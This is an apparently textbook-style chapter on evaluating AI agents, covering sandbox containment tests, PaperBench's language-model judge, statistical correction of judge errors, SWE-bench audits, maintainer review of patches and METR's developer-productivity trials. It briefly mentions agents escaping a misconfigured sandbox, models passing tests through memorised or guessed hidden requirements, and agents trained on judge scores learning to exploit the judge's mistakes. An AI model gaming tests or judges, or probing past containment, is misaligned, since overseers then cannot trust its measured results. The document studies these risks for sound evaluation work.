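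A misconfigured environment is especially dangerous because the evaluators believe the agent is contained. The shop should check its test setup before giving the assistant access, for instance by having a programmer try to send a one-cent refund from inside the sandbox and confirm that nothing reaches the real payment service. The test should also use separate passwords, so that a mistake in the network settings doesn't expose customers' accounts. Even a read-only connection to the outside world may be too much for an agent that looks for security weaknesses, so the evaluators may have to accept a less realistic test.

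## PaperBench: testing the language model that does the grading

Replayed conversations and Petri's invented scenarios both depend on a judge model, so their results are only as reliable as the judge's decisions. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested the judge model in *PaperBench* against human graders before relying on it. In this benchmark, developed at OpenAI, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. No simple program can grade such work, and an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt.

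### The task and its tree of criteria

PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives a paper, with clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code for the experiments, whereas CORE-Bench provides the original code. The agent may browse the web but not look at the authors' code, and 10 of 646 runs scored zero for breaking this rule. The agent also has to write a script that runs everything, and the evaluators run it on a fresh machine. This makes it harder for an agent to get credit for results it typed into a file.

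Each paper has a tree of grading criteria, which took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. The agent never sees it. The 20 trees contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three types. Of these, 3,674 ask whether the code is correct, 4,076 whether it ran, and 566 whether the results match the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats an old one, and its tree has three branches:

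| Branch | Weight | Criteria | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 2 | Training code (pass), comparison code (fail) | 50% |
| Code has run | 1 | Training finished (pass) | 100% |
| Results match | 2 | New method wins by the reported margin (fail) | 0% |

The score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 100% + 2 × 0%) / 5 = 40%, although the agent passed half the criteria. The weights also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score. Wrongly passing the last criterion would raise it to 80%, and wrongly failing the training code would lower it to 20%.

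The final result is the average over the 20 papers. One paper has 1,963 criteria, almost a quarter of the total, but counts for only a twentieth of the result.

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%, though both models are now old. With a scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

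### Checking the judge against people

The judge grades one criterion at a time. It receives the paper, the criterion, some of the earlier criteria for context, and the relevant files from the agent's submission. If there are too many files, it ranks them and reads only the top ten. It then explains its reasoning and gives a score of 0 or 1.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues created JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers. Some replications were written from scratch, and others were adapted from the original authors' code. People graded each replication on every criterion, and the researchers treated those grades as correct. The table gives each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of criteria deserving a pass that the model passed). A perfect judge has an F1 of 1.

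| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

A human grader would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader, which costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20. Using o1 would raise accuracy by one point but cost $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as running the agent.

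The o3-mini judge was best at checking whether results match (F1 of 0.94) and worst at checking whether code is correct (0.72), perhaps because comparing two numbers is easier than finding a mistake in a program by reading it.

JudgeEval is good evidence that o3-mini grades far better than chance, but it covers only five papers, and a judge that misreads one file may get dozens of related criteria wrong. AI agents' submissions may also contain mistakes of a different kind from those in JudgeEval's replications. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert and recommend testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

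Asking the judge for only a pass or a fail probably makes its grades more reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared language model judges with human graders and found F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a guess is less likely to be right with three options.

### The variant that doesn't run the code

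PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version that skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only whether the code looks correct. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues expect that agents could work for half as long, which would reduce the cost of running them from $8,000 to $4,000. The total would then be about $4,200 instead of $9,300, though most of this saving depends on their estimate of the shorter running time.

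On average, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 43.3% on the code criteria of the full benchmark, so Code-Dev measures that part well. But in the full benchmark, o1 scored only 4.5% on whether its code ran and 0.0% on whether its results matched. Code-Dev doesn't measure this gap between writing plausible code and completing an experiment. It can also miss differences between agents. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than o1 on code (35.4% to 19.5%) but lower on running it (1.8% to 5.7%).

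Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48), so Code-Dev explains about 23% of the variation in the full scores. They recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication. It also uses only the criteria that the judge grades worst. Other researchers still use it; for example, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests its method on a small selection of Code-Dev papers with the o3-mini judge.

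Having the judge score a whole branch at once also saves money. This cut the cost of grading one submission tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but it worked badly in other cases.

### Correcting a judged score

A judge's mistakes don't cancel out just because there are many grades. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 50% of disputes correctly. The judge passes 90% of the good attempts and fails 80% of the bad ones, so it wrongly passes the other 20%. The measured pass rate is

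0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, or 55%.

The size and direction of the error depend on how often the assistant is right. The judge would give 27% to an assistant that is right 10% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. Its raw scores are therefore too high for weak assistants and too low for strong ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. People label a sample of attempts, which shows how often the judge is right on good attempts (s) and on bad ones (f). The corrected rate is then

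(measured rate + f − 1) / (s + f − 1) = (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 50%.

The human labels also add uncertainty. If the judge grades 1,000 disputes and staff label 100 good and 100 bad attempts, the corrected score's 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 58%. The raw score's interval would be narrower, at 52% to 58%, but would miss the true value. If the judge grades 10,000 disputes instead, the corrected interval narrows only to about 43% to 57%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

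The shop could get an equally narrow interval without the judge by having staff label 200 random disputes. According to the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad attempts must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected score can improve on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. If PaperBench's judge is right 83% of the time on both good and bad work, it falls just short of the 85% threshold.

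The correction saves much more money if the shop can label one sample and reuse the judge's error rates for every new assistant. But that works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

### When errors differ between systems

Suppose a second assistant also gets 50% right, but writes such confident explanations that the judge passes 40% of its bad attempts instead of 20%. Its measured rate is 65%. Correcting this with the first assistant's error rates gives (0.65 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 64%. The correction has widened the apparent gap between two equally good assistants from 10 points to 14.

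Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
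| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gives the wrong answer about which model is better, with high confidence. The divisor, s + f − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

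PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels for each model and adjusts it by comparing the judge's grades on the labelled sample with its grades on the rest of the test. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ was the only method to identify the better model, though it overestimated that model's lead. It needs human labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled sample has a different pass rate from the test.

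Few evaluators would knowingly use a judge this poor, but the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge was better. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead there, but the raw grades put it 4.6 points behind and the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each system and making weaker claims when those rates differ.

Agent evaluations show signs of such differences too. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of laboratory planning, had Claude Mythos 5.1 regrade the work of six systems. Its grades matched the original outcome on 97% of Kimi K3's attempts but only 84% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. With just over 60 attempts for each and no human labels, we can't tell which grades were wrong.

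PaperBench's published agreement figures don't show whether its judge, o3-mini, makes different mistakes when grading different agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 5.0% on the code criteria, so the judge can't have wrongly passed much of its work. It may well make that error more often with a stronger agent whose code looks right but contains a subtle mistake. The judge also comes from the same company as three of the six models in the main experiment, so it may favour them.

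### Consistent judges that are still wrong

Running a judge twice is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it tests the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which grades papers written by AI research agents, each of two judges gave the same grade at least 93% of the time when it repeated a judgment, but the two agreed with each other on only 82.3% of criteria. On one group of criteria, one judge passed 12 of 30 submissions and the other passed 6, so at least one of them graded some submissions wrongly.

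Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judges with three human annotators on legal analysis. The judges agreed with one another far more than the annotators did, but each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. This suggests that the judges shared a standard that differed from the annotators'. It doesn't show that the judges were worse than people, because the annotators agreed so little about how comprehensive an answer was that their average may itself be a poor reference.

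*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to improve judges by clarifying their instructions. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that consistent judges often have a strong position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. It also found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a good result on JudgeEval is only weak evidence about how well o3-mini would grade refunds.

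Judges are more dependable when they rank systems that clearly differ. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a second judge scored research reports 8 points lower on average than the first, but reversed the order of only 1 of the 36 pairs of agents that the first had scored more than a point apart. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that a judge given criteria written for each task matched human rankings better than one given the same general instructions for every task. The paper also proposes using the judge's scores to train agents, which is riskier than using them for evaluation because an agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

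### How many questions a judged benchmark needs

If a judge likes one assistant's style and gives it half a point extra in every conversation, grading 1,000 conversations will give the same half point as grading 30. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this limits judged benchmarks. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5 on questions from three popular benchmarks and a fourth set of specially selected questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in systems' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from the choice of questions and judges. With a single judge, it can't rise above

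V / (V + J),

where V is the variance between systems and J is the variance caused by judges favouring different systems. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula.

For MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, this ceiling was 0.798 when the judges used the benchmark's own instructions. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge or 30 with two. Reaching 0.78 took 209 questions with one judge or 30 with three. One judge could not reach 0.80, a conventional standard, with any number of questions, but three judges could reach it with 30. The single judge's shortfall is small, but the example shows how quickly the number of questions needed rises near the ceiling.

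Better instructions helped more than extra questions. With a generic rubric on the same questions, reaching 0.80 took 18 judges instead of 3. Even with the generic rubric, a single judge could reach 0.80 on three of the four sets when Anand left out three judges that few people would use today, such as a deliberately weak one.

Published improvements are often smaller than these tests can detect. With the generic rubric and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, a single judge could reliably detect only differences of 0.54 points or more on the 0–5 scale. Anand found 17 papers claiming improvements on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54. The improvements may be real, but these scores are poor evidence for them.

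Asking the judge which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, almost removing it, though this experiment had only about a dozen systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in published comparisons of this kind. Evaluators therefore need to show the judge each pair in both orders. This method also ranks systems without measuring their success rates.

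PaperBench has 8,316 criteria, but one judge grades them all, so this limit still applies. The criteria are much more specific than a general score from 0 to 5, which gives the judge less room to favour an agent's style, but nobody has measured how much room remains.

### Judge noise and data noise at Airbnb

A score can also move when neither the system nor the judge's standard has changed. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, describes this problem at Airbnb, where engineers were typically looking for improvements of 1 to 3%. The judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data. A language model also wrote the reference answers, and about three quarters of them changed each time it regenerated them. An engineer who saw a 2% gain couldn't tell whether the product, the judge or the references had caused it.

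Airbnb now saves each reference answer and each of the judge's scores, and reuses them whenever the inputs are identical. More than half of the outputs from competing versions of a system were the same, so their scores no longer change between runs. Any remaining difference in scores comes from outputs that changed. Reusing results also makes evaluations cheaper, and an evaluation that fails after 8,000 examples can resume from there.

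With the references fixed, engineers can grade an example several times to see whether the judge is unsure about it. Scores of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.79 suggest a stable judgment, while 0.45, 0.83 and 0.52 don't. Grades can vary because the judge lacks knowledge, which a better judge could fix, or because more than one answer is acceptable, as with the shop's scratched lamp. Saberidokht warns that a majority vote over repeated grades brings the result closer to the judge's usual opinion, which may be wrong.

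Saving the scores has the same weakness, because it also saves the judge's mistakes. Saberidokht gives no figures for how often Airbnb's judge agrees with people, so the account is better evidence for faster and more repeatable testing than for accurate grading.

A cache can also mislead evaluators who don't know about it. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned saved replies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the replies had the same IDs.

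## SWE-bench: from passing tests to code that maintainers accept

Evaluators of coding agents often don't need a judge model, because they can run an agent's code to see whether it works. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, grades software repairs with tests that human programmers wrote. OpenAI has since audited those tests, and METR has checked whether the software's maintainers would accept repairs that pass them.

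### How an old bug becomes a graded task

Open-source projects keep public records of their work. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request". A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. Pull requests often include new tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves.

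In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then kept a task only if at least one test failed without the human fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

Suppose the shop's website once charged postage twice on orders of two items. A programmer fixed it and added a test that orders two items and checks that postage is charged only once. In a SWE-bench task, the agent would receive the original complaint and the code from before the fix, but not the test. It would submit a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the grader would run the new test along with older tests that check the rest of the website. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. The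 median SWE-bench task has 51 of these older tests.

This design looked realistic because the complaints came from real users and the projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, whereas most earlier programming benchmarks asked for a few lines. It also seemed to save work, since Jimenez and colleagues didn't have to write any tasks or answer keys and could add new tasks with little human effort. The benchmark was also hard. Claude 2, the best model they tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

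SWE-bench's definition of success was less realistic. It counts any change that passes the tests as a success, whereas in a real project a maintainer has to approve the change, and often asks for revisions first.

### Screening the tasks by hand

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. In one task, the issue describes a setting that the code ignores. The test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words the programmers chose while discussing the pull request, and the agent can't see that discussion. An agent that fixed the problem sensibly would still almost certainly fail.

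OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

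GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. Creating the new set took about 5,100 individual reviews, which made the benchmark more expensive to build. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

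### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

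| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | A test requires a function with a particular name |
| Tests check features that the issue doesn't request | 18.8% | The human fix resolved three issues, and the agent sees one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and these are more likely to have faulty tests. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is well above Epoch's estimate even if every other task is sound. The audit also had little chance of finding tests that are too lenient, because models would usually pass those tasks and OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed.

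The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that wasn't in the issue but was required by the hidden tests, and it correctly linked the parameter to a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. These findings don't prove that memory caused the rise, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination added to scores.

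OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and criticised many of its tests as faulty. The evidence for this doesn't depend much on OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI helped create the benchmark and anyone can compare OpenAI's examples with the public tests and issues. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better.

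### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and published the results in July 2026.

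In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), the engineers found 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI settled on about 30%.

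Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced or pointed models towards the wrong behavior. The engineers judged insufficient testing to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

The 30% estimate assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so the true share could be higher, or lower if the engineers judged tasks too harshly. They judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, but they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

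Models can evidently pass some of the broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks were broken and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of this, and models may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements on other tasks. Subtracting the broken tasks from the maximum would not correct the score.

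OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because pull requests were meant for people who could discuss the requirements. Such benchmarks should have fairer tests, but creating them takes much of the work that SWE-bench avoided by reusing existing pull requests.

### A checklist, and an agent that does nothing

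These faults also occur outside software repair. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is organised around outcome validity (whether a pass means that the task was done) and task validity. A benchmark has task validity if every agent with the ability being tested can solve its tasks, and no other agent can.

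SWE-bench lacks outcome validity when a patch passes its tests but leaves the bug in place. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found such patches on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Task validity is a separate requirement, which a browser task fails if nobody can finish it because a website no longer exists.

The checklist's items include whether the evaluator resets the environment between tasks, keeps the answers away from the agent, provides a program that solves each task correctly, and has checked the quality of the tests. A separate part covers reporting, such as whether the benchmark's creators disclose known flaws and compare agents with simple baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

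These counts don't show how much each problem matters, so Zhu and colleagues also measured the effects of some of the problems. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape. OSWorld understated one agent's score on its Chrome section by 28 points because websites had changed since the tasks were written, which broke 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

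The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. In the original version of τ-bench, this agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passes whenever a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In the same way, the shop's script that replies "done" passes every request that the assistant should decline. The do-nothing agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible.

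The staff should report the two kinds of request separately, and count a refusal as a pass only if the assistant looked up the order and gave the customer the right reason. Subtracting the script's 40 points from every assistant's score would not fix the problem, because a real assistant can wrongly grant a refund, which the script would never do. The staff should still run the script, since it costs almost nothing.

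In a later audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, found scoring flaws in all ten popular agent benchmarks they examined. They fully repaired two of the benchmarks and mostly repaired two others.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch that passes even perfect tests may be badly written, lack documentation or ignore the project's conventions. METR began to measure this in its *Research Update* (August 2025), in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. The issues had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

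Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the study is weak evidence of how often passing patches are mergeable. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would include none one time in 16. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. But the reviewers were not maintainers of these projects, and METR calls the time estimates very rough.

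In METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told whether a human or a model had written each patch. They could approve a patch or request changes, as in their normal work, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

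The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

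Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. With only 47 human patches, the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The tests clearly overstate how many patches are ready to merge, but the study doesn't establish precisely by how much.

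METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because OpenAI asked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular failing patch was good enough to merge. The models METR tested were also weaker than those of 2026, so more of their failures were probably genuine. With only one case in 27, the true share of issues with a valid failing patch could be as high as 19%.

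The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, which had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. It tested only one scaffold, and changing the scaffold alone can move a SWE-bench score by more than ten points. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may well write code that maintainers like better.

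### Whether developers finish sooner

A patch that needs repairs can still save time. In METR's 2025 study, the average patch needed 42 minutes of further work on a task that took 78 minutes by hand. A developer therefore saves time if instructing the agent, waiting for it and reading its code take less than 36 minutes in total. Test scores and maintainers' decisions can't show whether a patch saves time.

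In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured that impact directly in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after review.

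The trial estimated the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for the difficulty of each task. The result was 19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time. After the trial, they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

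Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on artificial tasks. Studies of real work had found gains of 14% to 51% in counts such as lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without more useful work getting done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before random assignment, so splitting a task in two or writing longer code would not have improved the result.

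The trial is strong evidence for its own setting, which is unusual. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them very well, so AI had less to add. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five of 21 possible factors contributed to the slowdown. They warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

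Belief and measurement may also differ in other settings. If the shop's staff say the assistant saves them an hour a day, the managers should treat this as an opinion until someone has timed the work.

### A follow-up that people avoided

METR started a larger trial in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that developers returning from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, so a small sample alone does not explain the inconclusive results.

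The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and Dubach reports that 30% to 50% withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the others. AI would cut the total time by 15%, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true saving could be much higher among the people and tasks the trial missed.

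Measuring time also became harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer supervises three agents for two hours, it is unclear how much of that time belongs to each task. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity. METR still believes AI probably made these developers faster by late 2025 and is redesigning the study.

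METR describes the result for the original developers as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread because the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the estimate for this group was essentially unchanged, when it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

The review also describes records of developers' activity from the analytics company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers and 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. Collecting these records doesn't require anyone to give up AI, which avoids the follow-up's main difficulty. But companies may make other changes while adopting AI, so the records can't show how much of these increases AI caused.

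### Cost, delay and the case for tests

Each step towards real use answers a different question, and the more realistic steps take more work.

| Method | Question | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | Can an agent score points without any ability? | Almost nothing | Minutes |
| Automated tests | Does the code pass the project's checks? | Several hundred dollars for 500 tasks with a leading model | Hours |
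| Audit of the tasks | Do the checks accept the right solutions? | At least 828 reviews for 138 tasks | One audit serves every later model |
| Maintainer review | Would the project accept the code? | 343 reviews by four maintainers | About five months after the newest model's release |
| Randomised trial | Does access to AI save developers time? | About $74,000 in pay for 246 tasks | Several months |

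The delay can make an accurate answer out of date. Becker and colleagues published their trial in July 2025, and by the time METR reported on its follow-up seven months later, the effect had probably reversed. A company that changes its agent every week can't wait that long or ask maintainers to review hundreds of patches after each change. Tests are the only method in the table that can compare many versions of an agent on real tasks overnight.

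Tests are also more consistent than people. A good test gives the same result every time it runs, while the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. A single maintainer's opinion is therefore a noisy measure of quality, even though it is closer than a test result to what the project needs.

Test scores can be too high and still rank models correctly, and METR does not claim that people should stop using them to compare models. Large differences in scores are the most trustworthy. Claude 2 solved about 2% of the original tasks, while the best models now solve about 80% of SWE-bench Verified. Removing bad tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, which is too small an effect to explain most of this increase, and the flaws OpenAI found could not explain most of it either.

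The evidence is weaker for models that are closer together. METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) from the test results and again from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
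| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.46. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench's range of task lengths is too narrow to estimate them well, and differences of a few minutes may be due to chance. But GPT-5's fall is consistent with METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Tests can rank models in the wrong order when one model writes working code that is harder to maintain.

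Tests are least useful for comparing the leading models on an old benchmark. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 30 tasks, and OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks. A gap of that size could arise just because one model is better at guessing what the faulty tests expect. Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong because incorrect patches had passed the tests.

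The shop could use most of these methods on a smaller scale. Its automatic check of the database works like SWE-bench's tests, and the staff can run it after every change to the prompt. Before launch, an experienced employee could read 50 conversations that passed the check and say which were good enough to send to a customer. After launch, the shop could flip a coin for each dispute to decide whether employees handle it with the assistant's help, and compare how long the two groups take, including any later corrections. The trial should include every dispute that comes in, because employees who can choose may leave out the ones where the assistant helps most.

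## Scoring benchmarks by their statistics and their validity

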